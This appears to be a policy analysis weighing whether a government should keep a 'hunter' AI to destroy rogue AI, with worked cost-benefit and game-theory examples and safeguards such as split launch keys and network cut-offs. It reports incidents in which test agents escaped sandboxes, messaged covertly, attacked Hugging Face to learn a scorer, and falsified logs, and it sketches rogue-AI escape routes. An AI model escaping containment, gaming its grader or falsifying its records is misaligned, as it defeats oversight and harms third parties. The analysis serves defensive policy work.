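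Every figure in this example is invented, including the $1,000 billion loss if the rogue AI goes unopposed. One unit of damage is $1 billion.

| Route | Yearly chance (*h*) | Would have happened anyway (*c*) | Damage (*D*) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 3% | 50% | 100 | 1.50 |
| Redirection | 1% | 20% | 80 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | 20% | 70% | 10 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | | 2.74 |

If *r* is 1%, *s* is 20% and *L* is 1,000, the benefit is 2.0, and the hunter does about $740 million more harm than good each year.

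Small changes reverse this result. If the hunter's chance of success is 40%, the benefit rises to 4.0 and the hunter is worth having. It is also worth having if 90% of the harm from theft would have happened anyway, because the total harm then falls to 1.54. The hunter breaks even at a success rate of about 27%, and nobody can currently tell whether a hunter would succeed 20% or 30% of the time.

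The damage from theft is easier to compare with past events. The example assumes that a stolen hunter would do about ten times as much damage as NotPetya. If it did only the same amount, the total cost would be 1.39 and the hunter would be worth keeping. The higher figure is defensible because a stolen hunter, unlike EternalBlue, could keep finding new flaws.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough value for *c*. Suppose a thief uses the hunter for two years, doing equal harm each month, and open-weight models catch up after six months. Three quarters of the harm would then have happened without the theft. With *c* at 75% for theft, the invented numbers used here give a total harm of 1.99 and a benefit of 2.00, which is nearly a tie.

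### Missing terms

The formula treats the terms as independent, but a rogue AI that its owners can't stop is probably also hard for a hunter to stop. Suppose four out of five such AI systems are fairly weak. Each would cause a loss of 250, and the hunter has a 24% chance of stopping it. The fifth would cause a loss of 4,000, and the hunter has only a 4% chance of stopping it. The averages are still 20% for *s* and 1,000 for *L*, but the benefit falls from 2.0 to 0.8 because the hunter mostly stops the AI systems that would cause smaller losses.

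The benefit should also include only what the government gains by keeping a hunter ready. If it could put one together during the emergency with a 15% chance of success, keeping one ready adds only five percentage points to that chance, and the benefit falls to 0.5.

Leaks can keep doing harm for years. If a theft does damage of 40 in the first year, and each later year's damage is 60% of the previous year's, the total is 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100. If the damage falls by only 10% a year, because the stolen model keeps finding new flaws, the total is 40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400. But free models would have caught up by the later years, so *c* would be higher too, and the two corrections partly cancel.

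The hardest problem is that nobody knows *r* or *L*, even roughly. Suppose an official thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. The average is 1.55%, which gives a benefit of 3.1 and slightly favors building. But the hunter does net harm of 2.54 a year if the lower figure is right, and net good of 3.26 if the higher one is. The official would be choosing to build because *r* might be 3%, for which there is very little evidence. The estimate of *L* comes entirely from argument, since no rogue AI has ever caused a loss on this scale.

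### The Hugging Face attack

The best available evidence about *r* comes from 2026 incidents in which an AI company's agents got into systems outside the company. The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI can exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the Internet. But they shared a service that supplied software packages, and they discovered they could use it to leave each other messages. They then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the Internet.

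Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did. Two of them work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

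Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

The attack seems to have faded before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended together. Hugging Face replaced at least some of the stolen credentials and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had first tried to fight the attack with AI models, including Anthropic's Opus. It used them to defend its own systems, which doesn't require a hunter.

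OpenAI's response began with an alert on 19 July about suspicious activity on its network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, asked Hugging Face about them, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI stopped the tests, disabled the 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it had locked away the weights and reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July it found and stopped another version still running.

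### Other incidents in 2026

Smaller incidents had already occurred in the same research environment. In May, agents in an unrelated training run found six Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online. The agents used these credentials to create a repository and a small program that relayed web traffic. An OpenAI team noticed some disallowed Internet access around that time, but agents still had access to the package service.

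In late June, agents took administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way out.

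During the attack on Hugging Face, agents also broke into a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal and stored files in someone's account on another service. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI later arranged to preserve the files as evidence and remove them from public view.

Finally, on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. The new agents used these to regain administrator access and take over a group of machines in OpenAI's cloud account. OpenAI wiped the affected machines and began rebuilding the rest. Destroying an AI does not remove what it leaves on the network, so a defensive AI that only destroyed the agents would have left these keys for others to find.

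### Whether any incident needed a hunter

Stopping these incidents did not require anyone to break into another party's machines. The agents' models ran in OpenAI's research environment, and the code they placed on Hugging Face's servers took instructions from there. OpenAI had authority over the models, Hugging Face had it over the servers, and the outside services could remove the agents' files. A government that launched a hunter on 12 July to destroy the AI responsible would have had to attack OpenAI, an American company that could have stopped the tests itself.

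The slow step was finding out what was happening. After the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were probably responsible, and the alert that started the inquiry concerned OpenAI's own network. A faster weapon wouldn't have shortened that delay, but a better response to the alert of 27 June might have prevented the attack.

Agents can also make recognition harder by falsifying the record of some of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found this, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

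These incidents suggest, but can't establish, that *r* was low in mid-2026. If May, late June, the attack on Hugging Face and 19 July are counted separately, owner-side shutdown was enough in all four incidents. Even if the four were independent, zero failures would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 53%. They all took place in one company's research environment, so they were not independent. The sample also leaves out any rogue AI that a company failed to notice.

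A supporter of the hunter can reasonably draw a more worrying conclusion. To get beyond its owner's control, an AI must escape its sandbox, copy its weights elsewhere, find computers to run on, and survive attempts to remove it. Until 2026, people could doubt even the first step. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape their test environments. If an escape is certain each year and the chances of the next three steps are 10%, 30% and 30%, the yearly chance of all four is 0.9%, close to the 1% in the example. OpenAI's account does not describe the agents copying their weights, but these agents were trying to pass a test and may have had no reason to do so.

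OpenAI also warns that criminals may use groups of autonomous agents in attacks. The criminals might run these agents on servers whose owners refuse to cooperate, which would make a hunter look more useful. But the agents would not be rogue, and allowing the hunter to attack them would make it easier to justify redirecting it at other targets.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The players in RAND's crisis exercise had a harder problem than OpenAI did. In the scenario, the first attack hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. By the second stage, the AI agents had begun taking over factories.

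Many players thought current capabilities were insufficient and that responding effectively might be "nearly impossible" once the AI had spread so far. In all four runs, players wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. They suggested measures ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and asked for a capability to counterattack effectively. This is the most direct evidence that officials in such a crisis would want something like a hunter.

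But the players gave higher priority to being able to analyse an AI and its attacks quickly, having infrastructure that could survive the attack, and writing a response plan in advance. The plan would include ways to identify, track and shut down compromised systems. A government could do much of this with the cooperation of the companies that own or supply the systems, and the players expected to need that cooperation.

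The players' need for Chinese help makes a hunter less attractive. In every run, they considered international cooperation, including with China, vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing set up beforehand. If an American hunter broke into Chinese data centres, the Chinese government might withdraw its help. Losing that help could reduce the chance of stopping the rogue AI by other means, and the estimate of *s* would have to include this reduction.

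The exercise can't provide a value for *r*, because its designers assumed the escape and deliberately concentrated on loss of control. It also did not test whether a hunter would work. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and in one run nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation, so the results are best treated as informed first reactions. The exercise is also not wholly independent of the proposal for a hunter, since Vermeer helped write both reports.

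### Stockpile or disclose

Even if a hunter is never lost or misused, its operator can do harm by keeping its exploits secret. A government that saves a software flaw for a weapon, instead of reporting it to protect its own citizens, leaves them exposed to anyone else who finds it. The NSA's long use of EternalBlue exposed US citizens in this way even before anyone stole the exploit.

Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, a paper from 2010, use game theory to study this choice. In their first model, two rival states use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can stockpile it, or disclose it to the software's maker, who repairs it immediately for everyone. The state doesn't know whether its rival found the flaw first. The model has two main quantities:

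- *p* is the first state's skill at finding flaws, and 1 − *p* is its rival's, so 0.5 means they are evenly matched;
- *δ* is the harm that each country suffers from criminals and other third parties while the flaw is unrepaired.

If only one state holds the flaw, it gets 1 − *δ* and its rival gets −1 − *δ*. If both stockpile the flaw, their advantages cancel out and each gets −*δ*. If either discloses it, both get zero.

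For evenly matched states and a *δ* of 0.2, the average payoffs are as follows, with state A's first.

| | B stockpiles | B discloses |
|---|---|---|
| A stockpiles | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.2, −0.3 |
| A discloses | −0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

A and B would both be better off if both disclosed. But each does better by stockpiling, whatever the other does, so both stockpile and each gets −0.2 instead of zero. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

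More generally, both states stockpile when

*p*(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2(1 − *p*)*δ*

holds for the first state and the matching condition holds for its rival. When they are evenly matched, this means that *δ* is at most one third. Above that, one of them discloses while the other keeps stockpiling. If one state is twice as skilled as the other, the weaker one starts disclosing when *δ* passes 0.2, but the stronger one can tolerate a *δ* of up to 0.5. Mutual disclosure is stable only in the extreme case where *δ* is 1, because a state that knows its rival will disclose can always gain by stockpiling.

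In the second model, the cyber-hawk game, a state uses the flaw to attack instead of storing it. If both states have the flaw, the one quicker to attack wins. There is no equilibrium in which both states disclose the flaw, and the state more inclined to attack always attacks, however skilled its opponent is.

The result depends heavily on how often two states find the same flaw. Moore and colleagues also try a version with a separate rediscovery rate, *ρ*, which they think is realistically about 10%. For evenly matched states, their payoffs imply that both stockpile until *δ* reaches (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*). This limit is 0.82 when *ρ* is 10%, so states would tolerate a great deal of harm to their own citizens, but it falls to 0.11 when *ρ* is 80%. If AI tools lead more people to the same flaws, as recent Linux bug reports suggest, governments have less reason to save exploits for a hunter.

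Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their models are simple, with only two states, attacks that always succeed, and no later retaliation. A hunter also differs from a single flaw because its operator can keep it and still use it to find and report flaws. The operator would have to decide which flaws to report and which to save. In *Disclose or Exploit?*, Chen, Han and colleagues apply game theory to the same decision, and they note that people reported more than 16,000 new flaws in 2018.

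### When victims can reuse an exploit

Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, challenge the conclusion that somebody must always attack. In each round of their model, a state can attack, hold the flaw in reserve or release a patch. It can also patch first and then attack while its rival is still updating its machines. Above all, a victim may capture the exploit and use it against the attacker, which they call ricochet. Buckeye may have done this with American tools.

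In one example, neither state attacks. The first state finds flaws easily but has a lot to lose. It gains 2 points a round by attacking, while its rival gains 20 by attacking it. The rival has a 90% chance of capturing an exploit and reusing it in the next round, so the first state would risk an expected loss of about 18 points to gain 2. Keeping the flaw secret is also dangerous, because the rival may find it independently. The first state therefore releases a patch. Its rival could work out an exploit from the patch, but that would take 20 rounds, and by then the first state would have updated all its machines.

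This peace is fragile because it depends on both the threat of reuse and fast patching. When Bao and colleagues removed ricochet from the example, both states attacked as soon as they found the flaw. When they kept ricochet but doubled the rival's patching time from 10 rounds to 20, the first state attacked.

They also tested their method on data from the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, a US military research agency, ran as a contest between automated hacking systems. With the method, the third-place team would have scored 268,543 points instead of 254,452, enough for second place and an extra $250,000 in prize money. This assumes that the other teams would have played the same way, but in a contest about strategy they might well have played differently.

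In practice, software owners probably patch too slowly for the peaceful result to hold. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with its partners, cites earlier research finding that disclosing a flaw or releasing a patch increases attacks in the short run. Disclosure can still be right, because attacks on that flaw eventually become useless. But a state that expects its rivals to patch late has a reason to attack before they do.

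Ricochet gives a hunter's operator a reason to hold back. If the operator's country depends heavily on computers and patches them slowly, every exploit the hunter sends out could be reused against it. This might discourage a government from using the hunter against an ordinary rival, which would lower the risk of redirection. In a rogue AI emergency, the same threat would probably not deter the operator, since the rogue AI would already be attacking its computers. Other governments could still record the exploits and use them later, a risk that the worked example leaves out.

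### A small chance of preventing catastrophe

Supporters of a hunter can accept that it would do all the harm in the example and still want to build it. Companies and governments could repair even the damage NotPetya did. A rogue AI that permanently disabled the world's food, power and communications might kill billions of people, and better security afterward would not bring them back. On this view, a hunter is like a fire brigade. A town keeps its brigade even though the brigade has accidents every year and the town may never face a fire that would destroy all of it.

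Keeping the hunter can reduce expected harm overall if a rogue AI could cause a large enough loss. Suppose the yearly chance of a rogue AI that causes a loss of a million units is only 0.01%, and the hunter has only a 5% chance of stopping it. The expected benefit is still 5.0 units, well above the 2.74 units of expected harm in the example. Frequent smaller harms would outweigh this benefit only if they also became very large.

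The strongest reply is that the hunter adds its own route to catastrophe. A thief could remove its safeguards and lose control of it. The rogue AI could capture it, or a small group could use it to disable everyone else's AI and seize power. A nuclear-armed state might also mistake the hunter's attack on its computers for the start of a war. Let *x* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would not have happened without the hunter. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, their size cancels out, and the hunter reduces the risk only if

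*r* × *s* > *x*

where *r* is now the chance of a catastrophic rogue AI. In the supporters' example, *r* × *s* is one in 200,000. With a 3% yearly chance of theft, the hunter would increase the total risk if more than one theft in 6,000 led to a catastrophe, even if every other route were perfectly safe. Nobody has enough evidence to rule that out. If *r* is 1% and *s* is 20%, the limit is one theft in 15, which is much easier to believe the hunter could meet. The argument from catastrophe is therefore much better for people who think a rogue AI is fairly likely than for those who rely on a tiny probability and an enormous loss.

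The Hugging Face attack gives some reason to take *x* seriously. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work well with other agents. It then tested the model's hacking ability with some safeguards off. A hunter would need the same qualities, and its operator would have to test it in a similar way. If the hunter escaped during a test, the operator could probably stop it in its own data centre, as OpenAI did with its agents, but digital vermin that carried their own weights would be much harder to stop.

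Supporters have a good answer to part of this, because *x* includes only catastrophes that would not have happened anyway. In a world where rogue AI is likely, models that can break into almost anything are probably common, so a stolen hunter would add little danger. The hunter would be most dangerous while such ability is still rare, but rogue AI is also less likely then.

However, where capable models are common, a government could also build a hunter on demand, so keeping one ready would save only the days needed to build it. Those days might decide the outcome if the rogue AI could do irreversible damage within hours. But in the Hugging Face attack, a hunter kept ready would have had no target for nine days.

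## Holding the capability more safely, or doing without it

An operator who wants a hunter/killer AI could run it only inside a guarded data centre, divide the authority to launch it among several institutions, store its parts separately, give it permissions that expire, or share control of it with a rival government. Two existing practices are also relevant to this choice: the American process for deciding which software flaws to disclose, and the limits that AI companies put on their most capable models.

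A government could also fight a rogue AI without keeping an AI built to destroy other AI systems. Cloud and network companies can agree to cut the rogue AI off, software makers can patch faster, and infrastructure owners can harden their systems and fit physical switches that no software can bypass.

| Proposal | What it narrows | Cost in speed or effectiveness | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
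| Guarded data centre only | Capture of the model in the field | Cannot reach machines that are offline | Redirection, seizure, theft by insiders, imitation |
| Split authorisation | Redirection, seizure | Delay, and a risk of blocking a justified launch | Theft, reconstruction, imitation |
| Separated parts | Theft of the whole tool | Time to assemble it, fewer realistic tests | Theft of a useful part, imitation |
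| Expiring permissions | Seizure, misuse of old orders | Hunter stops if the rogue AI blocks renewals | Theft of an unlocked copy, imitation |
| Joint control with a rival | Imitation by that rival, redirection against it | Two governments must agree in a crisis | Theft, leaks, imitation by others |
| Disclosing flaws by default | Harm from stolen exploits | Fewer exploits in reserve | Every route that involves the model |
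| Restricted release | Casual misuse, distillation | Fewer defenders can use the model | Theft, access through partners |
| Cut-off by providers | Needs no attack tool that someone could steal | Contains the rogue AI without removing it | Misuse of the cut-off |
| Patching, hardening and physical limits | Need no attack tool, and reduce harm from other people's | Years of work | Sabotage by insiders |

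### Keeping the model in one building

If the hunter's weights never leave a guarded data centre, victims can't capture a copy of it, whereas they could capture a copy of digital vermin. But staff can still redirect the hunter, an intruder can still give it orders, and every attack still sends its exploits outside the data centre.

The operator could limit outgoing traffic so that nobody can send the weights out quickly, but the hunter has to send traffic out too. If it sends one megabyte of exploits and commands to each of a million machines, it sends a terabyte in total, roughly the size of a frontier model's weights. A limit that delayed a thief by three months would delay the hunter by just as long. The operator would have to raise the limit in an emergency, and a thief could then hide the weights among the hunter's ordinary traffic.

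A hunter in a data centre also can't reach machines that are switched off or disconnected. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) imagines a rogue AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When the program detects that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, it restarts the AI. The hunter would have to find the pieces while they were inactive.

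### Splitting the authority to launch

An operator can divide a decryption key among several institutions so that none of them can unlock the hunter alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each institution receives one point on the line. Any two institutions can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one point gives no information about the key because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. An operator can require three or more shares by using curves of higher degree.

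The number of shares required for a launch matters a great deal. Suppose three institutions hold shares and decide independently. Each has a 10% chance of approving a wrongful launch and a 90% chance of approving a justified one.

| Who must agree | Wrongful launch goes ahead | Justified launch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One institution acting alone | 10% | 90% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
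| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show that requiring two of three institutions to approve a launch can prevent more wrongful launches than sole control while blocking fewer justified ones. Requiring all three prevents almost every wrongful launch but also blocks more than a quarter of the justified ones. The two-of-three rule loses its advantage if the institutions aren't independent, as with three agencies whose heads the president can fire at will.

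Approval also takes time. If a rogue AI doubles the number of machines it controls every two hours, a six-hour approval process lets it grow eightfold. A government could shorten the process by deciding beforehand who has to approve what, but the planning literature is unsettled on this. Gruetzemacher wants more severe measures to require approval from higher officials. He lists "countermeasure AI" among the mildest measures against a hostile AI, but in a footnote he puts Vermeer's tools in the middle class, alongside restrictions on critical infrastructure. A hunter that breaks into millions of foreign machines surely belongs at least in the middle class.

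A key that only unlocks the hunter doesn't limit what the hunter attacks afterwards. The institutions could instead sign each list of network addresses, and equipment outside the hunter could block traffic to any other address. This would make redirection much harder, because the equipment would still block any address an engineer added without the institutions' signatures. But the institutions would have to sign a new list whenever the rogue AI moved.

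### Separated parts and expiring permissions

An operator could store the model, the exploits and the control software with different organisations and put them together only in an emergency. If each part has an independent 3% risk of being stolen each year, the chance of losing all three in the same year is about 0.003%. But the chance of losing at least one is 8.7%, compared with 3% for a single store, so separation helps only if the parts are of little use alone. The software that recognises a rogue AI is of little use alone, but the exploits are not, and neither is a model that can find new ones. Storing the model and the exploits apart mainly means guarding two dangerous things, and the operator would still have to reunite them for tests.

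Permissions that expire work better against seizure. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should need regular cryptographic authorisation from people, enforced in hardware so that software can't override it. A hunter's operator could similarly use chips that run the model only if they have received a signed permission in the past 24 hours. An intruder would then lose control within a day unless they could also sign permissions. A new government would have to renew the old one's orders, which would give its lawyers a reason to review them.

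A thief could ignore the permissions by running an unencrypted copy on ordinary chips. The operator can make this harder with chips that decrypt the weights only internally, though researchers with physical access to such chips have repeatedly extracted secrets from them. Because the permissions expire, the rogue AI could also stop the hunter by blocking their renewal. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers, automatic devices that halt a runaway process, to cut the connection if they fail. A hunter built on the same principle would stop when no permission arrives, even if the emergency continues.

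### Sharing control with a rival

If the United States and China each held half of the key, neither could launch the hunter against the other. China would also have less reason to build its own.

Under joint control, more people know how the hunter works and could leak it. Suppose each government's staff have an independent 3% chance a year of losing a copy. The chance of at least one loss over ten years is then 46%, compared with 26% if only one government has a hunter. The chance would also be 46% if each government had its own hunter, so sharing adds to the risk of theft only if the rival would not otherwise have built one.

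The greater obstacle is getting the two governments to agree. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. A government with a working hunter would be in the Americans' position. Even after an agreement, either side could refuse to launch if the rogue AI was hurting its rival more. The two might also agree to launch too easily when the target belonged to a third country.

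Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience between rivals instead of threats of preventive war. The paper isn't about hunters, but a promise not to build one fits its approach, and the two governments wouldn't have to share a weapon. The promise would be hard to verify, because inspectors can't easily tell a hunter from any other model that is good at hacking.

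### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to keep knowledge that it could use as a weapon. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), agencies review newly discovered software flaws and decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for a time so that spies, police or soldiers can use it. The White House's November 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, makes disclosure the default unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

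The agencies weigh four kinds of "equities", or interests, according to CIO Dive: defence, commerce, international partnerships, and the operational needs of intelligence and law enforcement. The charter also allows options between secrecy and disclosure. The agencies can limit how the government uses a flaw, warn allied governments at a classified level, or tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. If an agency finds malicious activity involving a flaw already under review, the secretariat starts a new discussion on the next business day, as the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) explains.

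Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who released the charter, had worked at the NSA. According to University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter*, he defended keeping "some select capability" against extremely capable actors who might otherwise go unchecked, a description that would fit a rogue AI well.

Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017), in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, welcomed the charter's publication as a reversal of earlier secrecy. Critics still thought the process had too little outside scrutiny. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* proposed seven steps to make it more transparent and accountable.

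One way an AI that finds flaws would strain the VEP is by producing too many cases to review. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) says that Anthropic reported more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects six weeks after it began giving Mythos Preview to selected partners. The VEP didn't apply to those flaws because a company found them. If a government's AI found as many and a review board spent ten minutes on each, the board would need almost two years of 40-hour weeks. It could realistically review only the few flaws that someone wanted to keep secret, and would have to disclose the rest automatically.

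The other problem is that the charter applies only once the government knows about a flaw. If a hunter could find a way into a hospital's computers in an afternoon but has not yet been run on them, its operator has nothing to submit. The government could therefore report every flaw it knows about and still keep the capability. To close this loophole, the review would have to cover the model itself: what it can find, who may run it, and how often the operator must use it to search for flaws and report them.

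### An equivalent for weaknesses in AI systems

Suppose a government discovers a string of text that makes every model in one widely used family stop working. The government would want to leave the weakness in place to use against a rogue AI, but businesses that run the same models would want the developer to fix it.

The VEP assumes that a maker who learns of a flaw will usually patch it. AI developers can retrain the models they host or filter out the dangerous text, but they can't update copies that other people have downloaded. Some weaknesses may have no complete fix, as AI Now argues about prompt injection.

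Disclosure would therefore protect fewer people than it does with ordinary software. The government might also lose less by disclosing, because a copy that escaped before the repair would keep the weakness unless somebody, perhaps the rogue AI itself, retrained it. Telling the developer privately could protect most customers and still leave defenders a way to attack the escaped copy. The VEP's intermediate options already allow this kind of private disclosure.

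In one respect, publishing the details would be worse than publishing an ordinary flaw, because a rogue AI could read the announcement and later models might learn about the weakness from their training data. Secrecy is also risky, since a criminal might discover the text that exploits the weakness. A review board would have to represent everyone who uses the models, including people in other countries, and be able to meet without waiting for the next business day.

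### Restricted release in 2026

AI companies' limits on their own models offer some evidence of how well restricted access works. Examples include Anthropic's vetting for Mythos, its filters around Fable, and OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions for ordinary users.

Anthropic's filters have worked better than its access list. Hired testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone, but an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview the day it was announced, with help from a contractor's employee. A hunter's operator could give far fewer people access, but would probably still need contractors. AISI tested Astra without its cyber filters, so the attack results are little evidence of how well Astra's limits resist determined users.

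Restricting access also delays the benefits for everyone left off the list. Its main justification is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get an equally good model. That time is short, going by the four- to seven-month gap AISI measured, and defenders have repaired flaws slowly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that the limit is now how fast people can confirm, repair and patch the flaws that AI finds. Aspen Digital also points out that Anthropic didn't release the raw data behind its figures, so outsiders can't check how serious the flaws are.

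### Cutting a rogue AI off

A rogue AI needs computers, electricity and usually a network, and companies supply all three. These companies could agree in advance whose warning to trust, how much evidence to require before disconnecting a customer, and who pays if the customer was innocent.

Vermeer examined the extreme version, in which the United States shuts down the whole Internet without anyone else's consent. Networks use the border gateway protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the entire Internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change. Cutting cables would be slower. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, although disabling the 10 or 20 largest, along with important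 groups of undersea cables, would disrupt most traffic.

A narrower cut-off is much easier. The companies that connect a data centre to the rest of the Internet can isolate it by refusing to carry its traffic, and a cloud company can suspend a single customer. The police operation against Cobalt Strike worked roughly this way, and service providers took down most of the reported addresses within a week. That may be too slow to stop a rogue AI, and it may leave too many addresses online.

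Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as AI agents that drive each other into a runaway loop, from an AI that deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash, because breaking the connection usually ends the problem. Against a hostile AI, he wants deliberate steps, each kept in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

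Disconnecting machines leaves the rogue AI on them, and it can resume when the connection returns. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks Vermeer's tools would be more useful later, for removing an AI that other measures have already contained. He calls the tools hypothetical, and his view isn't fully independent because he peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper. But if he is right about the timing, containment would give the government some time to build a hunter, which weakens the case for keeping one ready.

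A cut-off can also be used for other purposes. Governments already order Internet shutdowns during protests, and an agreement about rogue AI would give them another pretext. Vermeer notes that a quick physical disconnection would require significant changes to the Internet's infrastructure. An off switch built into the Internet would itself be a permanent capability that people would be tempted to seize. Narrow agreements among many companies are less dangerous because each company can refuse, customers can get their service back, and a thief who obtains the contact list gains little.

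### Patching, hardening and physical limits

Patching security flaws reduces the damage that a rogue AI or a stolen hunter can do. It would also make a legitimate hunter less effective, since the hunter has to break in through the same flaws, so a government that funds both patching and a hunter is to some extent working against itself.

Melissa Hathaway, in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate large-scale repairs and invest in tools that repair flaws automatically. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to fix flaws without delay and notify regulators within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting one, according to Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026).

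In a comment on Schneier's blog about Hathaway's article, Clive Robinson expects discoveries of new vulnerabilities to fall sharply, because AI is mostly finding old mistakes that nobody had bothered to look for. If so, a few years of hard work fixing the backlog could leave both hunter AI and rogue AI with far fewer ways in. An anonymous reader objected that most intruders use passwords they have stolen or tricked people into revealing, which patches don't prevent. NotPetya spread partly through stolen passwords.

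Physical limits address the remaining risks. Gruetzemacher proposes that large power plants and grids have a rapid manual shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass. Restarting them would take two people, each with physical proof of identity. A rogue AI couldn't defeat these measures through software alone, though it could try to persuade or bribe the staff. If it had a 20% chance of winning over each of two people, independently, it would have a 4% chance of winning over both. An insider might still sabotage one plant, but can't use its manual switch to shut down others.

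Such measures have to be in place before the emergency, and they cost money. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, observe in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that governments have been deeply reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. Jackson (2026) partly answers this problem in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, so a country that absorbs them well may gain more from AI than one that develops it first. On his view, resilience is worth the money even if no rogue AI ever escapes. A hunter has no comparable everyday use, unless its operator uses it against ordinary targets or to find flaws for software makers.

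Gruetzemacher also hopes that resilience would deter a rogue AI by making a takeover harder to plan. Generous and colleagues warn that a rogue AI's motives could differ so much from people's that it might be impossible to deter or threaten. The case for resilience holds either way, because a manual switch works even if the AI can't be deterred.

### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to rival states. They argue that an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a rival gains less by attacking it, and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down.

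This approach could reduce imitation, since data centres that can survive an attack threaten nobody. However, it fits the rogue AI problem only loosely, because Frelinger and Mueller are mainly concerned with conflict between states. "Rideout" is also not a complete alternative to a hunter, since a programme to counter enemy AI might eventually build something very similar.

An anonymous blog critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), adds that China might interpret even the protective measures as preparation for a confrontation. That is possible, but other countries have less to fear from reinforced buildings than from stored software for breaking into their computer systems.

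### Machines whose owners refuse to act

Supporters of a hunter can object that most of these alternatives depend on cooperation. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this problem with his infrastructure measures, which require the AI to depend on systems the authorities can reach. A sophisticated AI may have spread to consumer devices or other equipment outside their control, which is the situation a hunter is meant to handle.

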